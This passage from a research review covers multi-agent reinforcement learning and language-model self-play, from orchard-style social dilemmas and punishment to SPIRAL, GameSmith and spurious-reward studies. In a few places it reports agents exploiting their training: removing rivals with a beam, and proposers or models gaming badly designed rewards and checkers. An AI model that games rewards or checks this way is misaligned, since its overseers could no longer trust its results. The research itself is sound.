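Suppose four agents share an orchard with 12 apples for two days. On the first day, each agent takes either one apple or three. Overnight, every remaining apple produces another, and on the second day the agents divide all the apples equally. If everyone takes one apple, eight remain and become 16, so each agent finishes with five. If everyone takes three, no apples remain and each agent finishes with three.

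| Number of other agents that take three apples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final total for an agent that takes one | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Final total for an agent that takes three | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Taking three apples instead of one always leaves an agent one apple better off, because the two extra apples would have become four by the next day and the agent would have received only one of them. If the other three agents are greedy, an agent that holds back ends up with one apple fewer and leaves each of the others with one more. An agent with the orchard to itself would do better to wait, because it would receive all four apples.

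A graph of the two rows is called a Schelling diagram. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses these diagrams to extend the definition of a sequential social dilemma to larger groups.

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) built a larger orchard as a computer game. Later researchers call versions of it Harvest. The chance that an apple grows back on a given step depends on how many apples lie within two squares: 10% with more than four, 5% with three or four, and 1% with one or two. If the surroundings don't change, the average wait is 10, 20 or 100 steps. With no apples nearby, nothing grows back until the next episode. Agents can also fire a beam that removes a rival for 25 steps.

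A single agent on a small map learned to harvest efficiently without exhausting the apples. Groups of self-interested agents went through three phases:

1. For about the first 900 episodes, the agents were clumsy enough for the apples to recover. They found no use for the beam and largely stopped firing it.
2. They then became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.
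3. After about 1,500 episodes, they began to remove one another with the beam. With fewer agents harvesting at any time, the apples lasted, and the total harvest rose slightly above its original level.

The second phase shows a risk of autocurricula outside zero-sum games. Every agent was becoming more skilful, and this made all of them worse off. The agents would have seemed to be failing to learn if judged only by their rewards.

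The recovery in the third phase came from agents using the beam to exclude competitors, not from restraint. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted the apples before the end of the episode. *Gossip Agents* (2026) also attributes sustainability in Harvest to the exclusion of competitors, but this is an interpretation of earlier work and doesn't independently confirm the result.

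In another experiment, only one of twelve agents had the beam. It took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested sustainably inside it, while the others generally exhausted the rest of the map. When all twelve had the beam and the map contained walled areas with a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard an area could take most of the apples for a long time. Perolat and colleagues note that people also manage some fisheries by dividing them into territories. They suggest that trial and error may sometimes be enough for sustainable use, without the bargaining and persuasion that people rely on.

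### Adding a dislike of unequal rewards

Hughes and colleagues wanted agents that could cooperate without driving one another away. They used groups of five in Harvest and in a second game called Cleanup. In Cleanup, as waste gradually builds up in a river, fewer apples grow in the field that depends on it, and with enough waste none grow. Cleaning the river earns nothing, so each agent does best by staying in the field while others clean. In both games, agents could fine one another with a beam that took 1 point from the user and 50 from the target.

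Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to produce good results for the group in either game. The researchers then changed the reward, using a formula from economics that describes people who dislike inequality:

*U* = *r* − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which the agent is ahead)

Here *r* is the agent's own reward, and each average covers all the other agents, counting zero for any with no gap in that direction. Hughes and colleagues loosely compare the α term to envy and the β term to guilt, though the agents need not feel anything. Because agents collect apples at different times, the program compares running totals in which older rewards gradually count for less.

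In the orchard, guilt can deter greed, but less effectively when other agents are greedy too. If one agent takes three apples and the other three take one each, it finishes with six and they finish with four. The average gap is two, so its adjusted reward is 6 − 2β. It would have had five by taking one, so guilt makes taking three the worse choice if β is above 0.5. If two of the other agents are also greedy, β has to be above 1.5 to deter it. If all three are, everyone finishes equal and there is no guilt, however large β is.

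The results in Cleanup were similar. In groups of five agents with the guilt term, two cleaned the river consistently and the group collected far more apples. The method worked only if a large share of the group had the term, because agents without it could exploit those with it. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little. Cleaning produces apples for others, which reliably reduces guilt, whereas the benefit of leaving an apple on the tree depends on how the apples around it are arranged.

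Envy, by contrast, did not help in Cleanup, but in Harvest one envious agent in a group of five was enough to make the harvest sustainable. The envious agent fined others that took too much, and they learned to take less. However, the fines used up much of what the group gained from the extra apples.

Hughes and colleagues argue that the envy and guilt terms both work by providing an early warning. An agent that strips a tree suffers the consequences much later, when it is difficult to learn which action caused them, but the resulting inequality appears at once. When the researchers delayed either signal, its benefit disappeared, which supports this explanation.

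Agents with these terms also gave up rewards in simpler tests. In one, an agent could press a button to send its remaining apples to another agent in a separate room. Ordinary agents never gained by pressing it, but guilty agents pressed it significantly more often. The added term therefore affects behaviour in more than one game, but because the designers put it there, the result doesn't show that social life produces such a term. Other researchers have tied rewards to genetic relatedness or let unselfish motives evolve.

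A simpler approach would be to reward every agent for the whole group's success. Hughes and colleagues object that this assumes the cooperation they want to explain, and that it may reward an agent for work it had no part in. When Ye and colleagues tried a shared reward in their Minecraft-like world, the agents completed fewer achievements than with separate rewards, probably because a shared reward gives an agent little information about which of its own actions helped.

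Reciprocity can influence selfish agents without changing their rewards. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) placed a self-interested learner in Cleanup with partners that imitated its level of helpfulness. The learner came to clean much more, and earn more, than agents in selfish groups. This worked nearly as well when the partners had to learn for themselves which actions were helpful. The selfish learner adapted to a social pressure, but the designers built in its partners' tendency to reciprocate.

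### Who pays for the punishment?

An agent that fines others loses some of its own reward, while the whole group shares the benefits. Each agent therefore does better if another agent does the fining. An agent that behaves well but leaves the punishing to others is a second-order free rider.

Suppose the orchard has guards who fine any greedy agent two apples. A lone greedy agent now finishes with four apples instead of six, so it does better to hold back and finish with five. But if each guard loses half an apple by keeping watch, it finishes with 4.5, while an agent that holds back without keeping watch still finishes with five. Agents that learn from reward will therefore tend to stop guarding, and once too few guards are left, a greedy agent will again finish with more apples than one that holds back.

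*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021) works through a similar case with a common fund. Agents that contribute to the fund without punishing anyone always earn more than agents that also punish defectors. One remedy in the case study is for punishers to spend more and punish these free riders as well. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) notes that punishment harms both the punisher and the punished, and can lower the group's combined reward.

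This is the basis of Leibo and colleagues' no-free-lunch argument in their paper on autocurricula. Punishing those who fail to punish also reduces the punisher's own reward, so it creates a third dilemma, and the sequence could continue.

Some models suggest that the series of free-rider dilemmas can stop early. *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012) describes a simulated population whose members contribute in advance to a shared system of punishment, which makes it easy to see who hasn't contributed. If the system also punishes these free riders heavily enough, cooperation lasts and nobody has to solve a third dilemma.

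Leibo and colleagues reply that models which avoid the higher dilemmas tend to leave out real difficulties. Some assume that monitoring takes little effort, and others that large numbers of people can easily coordinate punishment. Still others rely on reputation, which gives cheats a reason to fake a good one. These objections are reasonable, but they show only that further dilemmas are likely when such difficulties are serious, not that they always arise.

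Experiments with learning agents haven't settled the matter. Leibo and colleagues report "hints of emergent institutions", such as the envious agents that policed Harvest. But the designers had given the agents both the ability to fine others and a reward term that could make fining worthwhile, so the agents didn't have to work out who should take on the burden of punishing. The agents in Perolat's orchard gained directly from removing their rivals. None of these experiments shows agents solving a second-order dilemma on their own and then facing a third-order one. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues add that learning in such models usually settles into a fixed pattern or a cycle rather than producing an endless sequence.

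### Crowding as a source of new behaviour

The agents in Perolat's orchard relieved overcrowding by removing one another. *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) introduces a method that uses overcrowding to make agents explore. The method is named after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that populations grow as incomes rise.

The method divides agents into species, and all members of a species share one policy network. They live on a set of islands, each of which is a separate copy of the game. Training repeats four steps:

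1. The program assigns the members of each species to islands at random, using a probability for each island.
2. The agents on each island play one episode together.
3. The program trains each species' network on the experience of all its members.
4. It raises a species' probability for islands where its members did better than average and lowers it for the others.

Each island has a weight that determines its probability μ, and the fourth step changes the weight by

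α × μ × (*f* − *f̄*)

where α is a small constant, *f* is the species' average reward on that island and *f̄* is its average over all the islands. If a species is split evenly between two islands and earns 10 on one and 6 on the other, then *f̄* is 8. The first weight rises by α and the second falls by α. The full method also adds a bonus to *f* for islands where the species is rare, so that no island empties completely.

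Success on an island brings in more agents, which then compete for the same resources. A policy that worked in a small group may fail in a crowd, so the agents have to find a new way to earn rewards. This is an autocurriculum, but its resemblance to natural selection is limited. The total number of agents never changes, so a species can grow on one island only by shrinking elsewhere. Leibo and colleagues compare the process to migration.

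They tested it with a game called Clamity, in which agents start as free-swimming larvae and can settle at any time to become clams. A settled clam grows a shell and filters food for the rest of the 250-step episode, but it can't move again. Richer food lies more than ten steps away, out of sight. Each step a lone agent spends swimming is one less step of feeding, so it learns by trial and error to settle immediately and never finds the richer food.

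Clams stop feeding when their shells touch, so crowded agents learn to swim away from one another. Some reach the richer food, and the shared network learns from their experience. For a fair comparison, the researchers measured how well one member of each species did playing alone.

| Training | Result when playing alone |
|---|---|
| Alone, ordinary reinforcement learning | Never found the richer food |
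| Alone, with an added reward for curiosity | Found it occasionally, mostly early in training |
| In groups with a fixed size of 32 | Found it, but less consistently, and later went back to settling early |
| In groups of changing size | Found it and kept using it |

Competition clearly helped, but much of the benefit came from crowding, since groups fixed at 32 agents also found the food. The researchers had chosen 32 because the most successful islands had settled at about that size, so letting group sizes change also saved them from guessing a good number. The game also suited the method, because crowding pushes agents outwards and the richer food was further out.

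A second game tested whether agents would divide up the food. They ate two kinds of shrub, and an agent earned more by eating the same kind repeatedly. Its reward dropped back to 1 whenever it switched. Each kind of shrub slowed the growth of the other, so an agent that ate only one kind helped those that ate the other. Populations of four species, each with its own network, earned more than populations of one, both in total and per agent. Each of the four networks could learn one diet, while a single network had to learn both and when to use each.

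Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues caution that population pressure doesn't make agents search without limit. The search depends on competition, and agents often fail to find cooperative solutions.

### Unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together may learn only one another's habits, as the sumo wrestlers did. Melting Pot, a set of transfer tests first released in 2021, checks for this by giving trained agents unfamiliar partners. In the procedure that *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) describes, a group of agents first trains in a game and so learns its rules and layout. The researchers then put some of these agents in the same game with others they have never met, usually alongside familiar ones, and measure how well the trained agents do without further learning.

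*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced the original version, which had about 85 test scenarios. Its creators trained the unfamiliar partners with reinforcement learning instead of programming each one by hand. They say that good solutions seem to require an understanding of trust, generosity and forgiveness, as well as stubbornness and deception. A high score would not show that an agent has this understanding, since it might do well by following a simple rule that suits most partners.

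Researchers later held a contest based on Melting Pot. *Beyond the high score* (2025) explains that the organisers rescaled each entry's average reward so that the worst earlier agent scored 0 and the best scored 1. An entry that scored above 1 beat the best earlier agent, but that agent may not have been very cooperative. An entry can also do well overall by excelling in scenarios that require little cooperation. The analysis therefore combines the scores with a list of each scenario's cooperative demands to estimate a profile of each entry's abilities.

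These tests take a great deal of computing power. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, present a faster set of sequential social dilemmas and use Schelling diagrams to check that each game is a social dilemma. Faster games make longer training practical, which matters because an autocurriculum that stops early may have stopped only because training ended.

A skilled companion doesn't necessarily help an agent learn. Ye and colleagues trained new agents alongside an expert in their Minecraft-like world, where sharing tables had helped agents. The new agents averaged 14.4 achievements when they could see the expert and 15.4 when they couldn't, a difference well within the variation between runs. An extra training signal meant to encourage learning from others raised the average for agents that could see the expert only to 15.4.

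With language models, agents can also cooperate by making proposals and promises. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues cite a program that combined self-play methods with a language model and reached human-level performance in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances they can break. Diplomacy is a much richer mixed-motive setting than an orchard. But the language model had learned from human writing before it negotiated, so the result doesn't show that competition and cooperation among agents would produce such negotiation by themselves.

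## Self-play between language models

A language model, like the one in the Diplomacy program, is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Most earlier self-play agents started from random weights, but a language model can suggest a move in a new game as soon as it is given the rules.

The goal is also different. Researchers use simple games such as tic-tac-toe as practice, hoping that the model will reason better about mathematics and science. They don't need it to excel at the games themselves, so the results of transfer tests matter most.

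Human text also makes those results harder to interpret. A program that starts from random weights and ends up playing Go well must have learned to do so in training. A language model that gets better at mathematics after playing poker may have learned something new, or it may just use skills from its original training more often, which researchers call elicitation.

Self-play is an alternative to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In that method, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe it in *Checking the Checkers*, the model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks each one against a known answer or a set of tests, and training makes the successful answers more likely. This requires a supply of problems with reliable answers. Self-play in a game does not, because the rules determine the winner and a copy of the model serves as the opponent.

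### SPIRAL

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on three two-player, zero-sum games. In tic-tac-toe, both players see the whole board. In Kuhn poker, each player holds one card from a deck of three and can bet, call or fold. In the third game, the players negotiate over resources without knowing how much the other side values them.

One network plays both sides, and its instructions tell it which role it has. On each turn it reads a description of the game, writes out its reasoning and chooses a move. The only reward comes at the end, when the winner receives 1 and the loser −1, or both receive 0 for a draw. The algorithm then makes everything that a player wrote during the game more or less likely, in proportion to

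*A* = *R* − *b*

where *R* is the player's result and *b*, the baseline, is the result that the program expects. Liu and colleagues keep a separate baseline for each game and role and update it after each game:

new *b* = 0.95 × old *b* + 0.05 × *R*

Suppose the first player at tic-tac-toe averages a reward of 0.4. The two players' results always cancel, so the second player averages −0.4 and a single baseline for both roles would stay near 0. Each win would then count as 1, even though moving first makes winning easier. With separate baselines, a win counts as about 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. A good baseline reduces the random variation in learning without changing its average direction.

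Without separate baselines, the model gradually stopped reasoning, which Liu and colleagues call "thinking collapse". Its reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, until it wrote little more than "bet". Its score on mathematics problems fell from 35% to 12% at around the 150th update. With the baselines, the reasoning stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters. Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to noisy updates. The reward also depended only on who won, so it gave the model no direct incentive to keep reasoning.

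The researchers tested the models on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two covering science and general knowledge. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The table gives the average scores.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
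| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play improved every model's average score and outperformed imitation each time. But the three base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the other two gained only 2.0 and 1.4. Other kinds of training may therefore provide some of the same improvement.

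The comparison with the base models is fairer than in some similar work, because Liu and colleagues gave the base models a few worked examples in the prompt and gave the trained models none. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat this kind of prompting, which requires no training. On the two non-mathematical benchmarks, the trained version of Qwen3-4B-Base still scored 9.5 and 11.3 points higher than the base model.

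### Did the opponent have to improve?

Liu and colleagues also trained models against fixed opponents. Training collapsed against an opponent that moved at random. The learner improved at first against either of two existing language models, then levelled off. Its win rate against one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores improved less than with self-play. The researchers conclude that the learner had learned to exploit patterns in one opponent's play.

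The self-play model, by contrast, won between 50.9% and 52.3% of its games against a version of itself from 16 updates earlier. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the games stayed challenging as the model improved. However, near-even results can't rule out cycling. The difference in reasoning scores is better evidence for self-play.

To find out what carried over from the games to mathematics, the researchers had another language model, GPT-4.1, look for three habits in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. One habit was to consider each case separately, as when a poker player with the lowest card works out that folding loses one chip and calling loses two. Late in training, this habit appeared in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. Calculating expected values appeared in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. The model reasoned in similar ways in both settings, but these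 figures don't show that it learned the habits from the games, because people also work through cases in the text that language models learn from.

Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score by 9.4 points to 43.4, compared with a gain of 10.5 points from training on all three games. Kuhn poker has only three cards and a few possible decisions, so it can't support a long series of new strategies. If such a small game provides most of the benefit, the benefit probably doesn't come from the kind of arms race that taught the hide-and-seek agents to use ramps.

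### GameSmith and the contribution of imitation

One response is to supply more games. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write them. Each game follows one of three templates based on SPIRAL's games: placing pieces on a grid, betting, or negotiating. Fixed code assigns the rewards and keeps hidden information hidden. The language model writes only the parts that define the game, such as which moves are legal and who has won.

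Code can run without errors and still implement the wrong game, so a second model, from a different model family, writes its own version from the same description. The researchers replay both versions from the same starting conditions and reject the game if any outcome differs or if it duplicates another game. This produced 26 new games, which together with SPIRAL's three make 29 game families. These contain 336 variants, of which 163 change the rules or size of the game and 173 change only how the text presents it.

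Training had two stages. First, Qwen3-32B played the games against itself, and a smaller model learned to imitate its reasoning and moves. The smaller model then improved by self-play. With hundreds of variants, each one comes up too rarely for a separate running average to be reliable, so Li and colleagues used a different baseline:

*b* = (*K* × *ȳ* + *κ* × *m*) / (*K* + *κ*)

*K* is the number of other recent games of the same kind in the same role, and *ȳ* is their average result. *m* is a prediction based on the game's rules and size and the player's role, and *κ* sets the prediction's weight. The researchers set *κ* to 4 and played each chosen game five times, so the average of the other four results counts as much as the prediction. For example, an average of 0.5 and a prediction of 0.1 give a baseline of 0.3. The method also subtracts a rough estimate of how good the player's current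 position is.

Li and colleagues tested the models on 13 benchmarks. SPIRAL used a different set of eight, so the two projects' scores aren't comparable. Li and colleagues also trained models to imitate the same teacher on other material, using the same amount of text each time.

| Model | Before | Imitation: non-game problems | Imitation: SPIRAL's games | Imitation: GameSmith's games | GameSmith's games, then self-play |
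|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Qwen3-4B-Base gained 19.4 points, 17.0 from imitating a larger model and 2.4 from self-play. Across the four models, self-play added 0.3 to 2.8 points. With SPIRAL's type of baseline on the same games, self-play added only 0.2 points for Qwen3-4B-Base and slightly lowered the scores of two other models.

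Most of the gain from imitation didn't depend on games either. Imitating the teacher's solutions to logic, tracking and mathematics problems brought Qwen3-4B-Base to 60.8, 1.7 points below its score with the new games. Mistral-Nemo scored 5.8 points higher with the ordinary problems than with the games. The games have a practical advantage because they needed no datasets with known answers, while the ordinary problems came from eight. They also gave Qwen3-4B-Base a higher mathematics score (45.7 against 40.6), although they contain no mathematics problems.

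Another control shows that learning to make the right moves in the right form was not enough without the written reasoning. When Li and colleagues kept the same games and moves but removed the teacher's reasoning, Qwen3-4B-Base's score fell to 28.8, far below where it had started.

Adding variety to the recorded games helped more than adding more of them. With the number of recorded games held constant, the average score after imitation rose from 59.1 with four families to 63.5 with 23. With all 29 families, about 1,000 recorded games were enough to reach 62.3, and further games made little difference. This agrees with the XLand and AdA results on varied tasks.

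GameSmith's small gain from self-play is compatible with SPIRAL's larger one. SPIRAL started from base models without a teacher, whereas every self-play run in GameSmith started from a model that had already learned from one. Imitation and self-play may provide largely the same improvement, so whichever comes second has less to add. If so, self-play can partly replace a stronger teacher, which would be most useful to developers who don't have one for their model.

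### Adding a cooperative game

*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B, which could already reason well, on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give one another hints about their cards. It kept the results of different roles separate, much as SPIRAL does.

Training with MARSHAL raised the model's average on seven benchmarks from 60.74 to 62.79 when it worked alone. SPIRAL's method reached 63.75, so the cooperative game gave no advantage there. MARSHAL did better when several copies of the model worked on a problem together. Its average rose from 72.45 to 75.96 when the copies debated, compared with 73.41 for SPIRAL's method, and from 79.14 to 82.15 when they collaborated, compared with 80.05 for SPIRAL's. These results suggest that playing games with others helped most on tasks that involved teamwork, though the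 differences are small. The largest reported gain, 10 points on a mathematics competition, amounts to three more correct answers out of 30.

Yuan and colleagues also found that fixed opponents produced narrower skills. A model trained on tic-tac-toe against a fixed expert became better at tic-tac-toe than the self-play model, but worse at Connect Four. A model trained on Kuhn poker against a fixed opponent scored zero on every other game, including tic-tac-toe. It may have lost the ability to produce usable moves, since even weak play would probably earn a few points.

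### Models that write their own problems

In proposer-solver methods, a model plays against itself by setting problems for itself to solve instead of making moves in a game. In Absolute Zero (2025), one model writes programming problems and solves them, while a program runs the code to check that each problem is valid and each answer is right. The method needs no outside collection of problems, although the model was first trained on human text.

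The main difficulty is how to reward the proposer. In a zero-sum game, the proposer would gain whenever the solver failed, so it would learn to set impossible problems. According to a blog post by the venture capital firm Amplify Partners, Absolute Zero gives the proposer no reward if the solver never succeeds, and otherwise gives it more reward the less often the solver succeeds. The proposer therefore does best by setting problems that are hard but possible.

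Another option is to aim for a success rate of 50%, but the post cites an objection from Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, that a proposer could meet that target by flipping a coin and asking the solver which side it landed on. The solver would be right half the time and learn nothing. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* reported needlessly complicated problems, which are a similar fault.

Li and colleagues place R-Zero, another system that starts without a set of problems, in the same line of work. Some of these methods reward an answer that agrees with most of the model's own attempts, instead of checking it with a program. This allows a wider range of subjects, but the model can reinforce its own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of faulty checking and conclude that random errors mostly slow learning. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous, because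 they can halt its progress or make its performance collapse. A game engine that correctly determines the winner avoids this problem, which is one reason to prefer games even if they are further from the tasks people care about.

### New skills or existing ones?

Some improvements in reasoning require no useful feedback. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with several kinds of reward, some deliberately useless. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test.

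| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common answer among the model's own attempts | 27.1 |
| A chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing, because the program assigned rewards at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, yet they produced almost three quarters as much improvement as correct rewards. The same random rewards usually had no effect on Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse. The gains also nearly disappeared on a 2025 competition whose questions were newer than the models' training data, where flawed rewards changed scores by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

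In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a limit on changes in probability that the hide-and-seek training also used. With a 20% limit, a word with a probability of 0.9 stops falling at 0.72, but clipping never stops it from rising, because its upper limit would be 1.08. A word with a probability of 0.01 stops rising at 0.012. Random pushes up and down therefore don't quite cancel, and the model drifts towards what it already tended to do.

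Qwen2.5-Math tended to reason by writing code, although it couldn't run it. Its answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. Training with useless rewards increased the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%.

Researchers disagree about this explanation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the training makes Qwen models recall memorised test answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also raises the possibility that the test problems were in the models' training data, and suggests that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are.

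Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. The study compared two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its main training on text and one from slightly later, after training on more carefully chosen material had begun. Both versions learned from the same written answers with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9. When the earlier version had written them, the later version gained only 4.5 points on average, although in one exceptional run it rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. Mao and colleagues conclude that training can bring out abilities that a model has but doesn't yet use reliably.

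This makes elicitation a serious possibility for self-play too, although the evidence is indirect. Shao and colleagues' main experiments used Qwen2.5 models, and the self-play projects mostly used Qwen3. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained little from SPIRAL, but Octothinker gained 8.0 points, so the benefit isn't limited to Qwen.

Much of the weakness of SPIRAL's base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, was probably a failure to follow the rules and apply what it knew. Before training, it won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while random moves won 24.5%. Its average win rate over six games was 18.7%. Self-play raised that to 59.5%, but an instruction-tuned model without SPIRAL's training averaged 57.6%.

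Liu and colleagues present the random opponent as a control for useless rewards. It rules out that playing any game would have been enough. But beating a random opponent still depends partly on how well the model plays, so those rewards weren't purely random. A more direct control would keep the self-play games but choose the winner by coin toss. The weaker results against fixed opponents show that the choice of opponent matters, but a changing opponent might just be better at eliciting existing skills.

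Success on problems that the original model never solves, however many times it tries, would be stronger evidence of new skills. SPIRAL and GameSmith instead report how often a single attempt succeeds, which also rises when a model becomes more consistent at things it could already do. This limitation, the large effect of one tiny poker game, and GameSmith's small gains after imitation make elicitation of existing skills the more likely explanation for most of the improvement. Self-play may still teach some new skills, but these experiments don't show how many.

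### Use by the largest AI companies

There is little public evidence about whether the companies with the most advanced models use such training. Amplify Partners' undated post, apparently from late 2025, describes SPIRAL and Absolute Zero as early academic attempts and reports that nothing had yet approached "industrial scale and reliability". It also quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that language models had no equivalent of self-play, and Brown as saying that self-play is much harder to use in real-world domains than in two-player zero-sum games.

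According to the post, most AI companies used language models to write training problems, but as a separate step before training, so the problems didn't adapt as the learner improved. The post is an investor's second-hand account from about a year ago, so it can't establish what the companies were doing privately then or what they do now.

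## How the training pressures compare with those on social animals

Much of the appeal of autocurricula comes from a comparison with animals. If dealing with rivals and companions made primates more intelligent, it might do the same for simulated wrestlers or language models. This reasoning relies on the social intelligence hypothesis, but biologists still disagree about how much the hypothesis explains.

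### Brain size, group size and diet

Most tests of the hypothesis compare species. Among monkeys and apes, species that live in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar made this correlation famous in the 1990s. The usual explanation, as Ashton and colleagues summarise it, is that an animal in a larger group has more relationships to remember and manage.

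Diet may predict primate brain size better than social life does. Ashton and colleagues cite a 2017 analysis by DeCasien and colleagues, which found a strong relationship between large brains and eating fruit. Spider monkeys, which live mainly on fruit, have larger brains for their size than howler monkeys, which eat leaves. Fruit is hard to predict and doesn't last long. In *Why big brains?* (2021), diet appeared in all the models that best fitted the primate data, although brain volume also correlated with two measures of social life. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, conclude that both causes matter.

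*Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026) suggests that in primates, body size changes first and brain size changes later. In monkeys and apes, the brain then keeps growing until it is larger than expected for their body size. The paper links this extra growth to demanding social skills, but the delay between body and brain changes doesn't show what made the brain grow.

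The pattern is weaker outside primates. *Why big brains?* found that ecology shaped brain size in carnivores. *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* (2012) reports no link between social life and overall brain size in that group, though more social species had a relatively larger cerebrum. Ashton and colleagues add that an owl that doesn't live in groups has one of the largest forebrains of any bird, relative to the whole brain. In a comparison of 1,200 bird species, those with larger brains were more likely to live where conditions vary.

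Even a reliable correlation between group size and brain size wouldn't show that living in groups caused brains to grow. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) point out in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* that brains may have grown for other reasons and then made larger groups possible. Brain size is also only a rough guide to intelligence, so other researchers have tested animals directly.

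### Tests of living animals

MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013), in *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, tested six lemur species that live in groups of different sizes. In the social test, a lemur could take food placed in front of either of two people. One could see the food and pulled it away if the lemur approached. The other had their back turned, sat sideways with the food behind their head, or wore a headband over their eyes. Ten animals of each species took the test, and guessing would have given a score of 50%.

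| Species | Typical group size | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ring-tailed lemur | 15.6 | 75% |
| Black lemur | 9.9 | 58% |
| Brown lemur | 8.5 | 63% |
| Coquerel's sifaka | 6.1 | 64% |
| Ruffed lemur | 5.4 | 48% |
| Mongoose lemur | 3.0 | 55% |

Species with larger groups scored higher, by about 1.65 percentage points for each extra member. Group size didn't predict scores on a second test, which measured how well the animals could hold back an impulse. Brain size didn't predict scores on either test. Group life may therefore improve an animal's skill with others without making it more intelligent in general, which would count against the hope that competition among agents will produce general ability. But the correlation comes from only six species, and ring-tailed lemurs had both the largest groups and the highest scores. With ring-tailed lemurs excluded, group size predicted success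 only when one person had their back turned.

Evidence from Australian magpies suggests a broader effect. Ashton and colleagues report that birds that did well on one of four tests tended to do well on the others, and none of the tests involved other birds. Birds in larger groups did better, and differences in food intake, body size or wariness of new objects didn't explain this.

In *Aggressive interactions influence cognitive performance in Western Australian magpies*, Speechley, Ashton and colleagues (2024) returned to the same population to see which parts of social life mattered. They watched the birds for 765 hours and recorded who attacked whom. They also tested how quickly each bird learned which of two shades of a colour marked a well containing cheese. A bird passed when it chose correctly in 10 of 12 consecutive trials.

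Several groups had recently split, and magpies in larger groups again learned faster only in an analysis of 33 birds whose groups had stayed about the same size for four years. In the main analysis of 47 birds, aggression predicted learning better than group size did. Birds that other magpies often attacked during the breeding season learned faster, while birds that had aggressive encounters with more groupmates learned more slowly. Speechley and colleagues suggest that frequent targets have more need to learn the signs of an attack. Because they only observed the aggression, they can't rule out stress or personality differences as the explanation.

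Japanese macaques showed almost the reverse of the lemur result. Kaigaishi and Yamamoto (2024), in *Higher eigenvector centrality in grooming network is linked to better inhibitory control*, gave free-ranging monkeys eight tests. Monkeys with strong grooming ties to well-connected partners did better on one test of impulse control. They did no better on the other impulse control test, either of the two social tests, or any of the four tests about objects, space and quantity.

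A breeding experiment comes closer to testing selection itself. Since 1984, researchers in France have kept two lines of Japanese quail that differ in how strongly they seek company. In the early generations, the researchers placed each chick on a treadmill that carried it away from other chicks. They bred one line from the chicks that walked furthest to reach the others, and the other line from those that walked least. In *Japanese quail (Coturnix japonica) selected for high social motivation rely on conspecifics*, Seressia, Morel and colleagues (2026) tested birds from the 78th generation.

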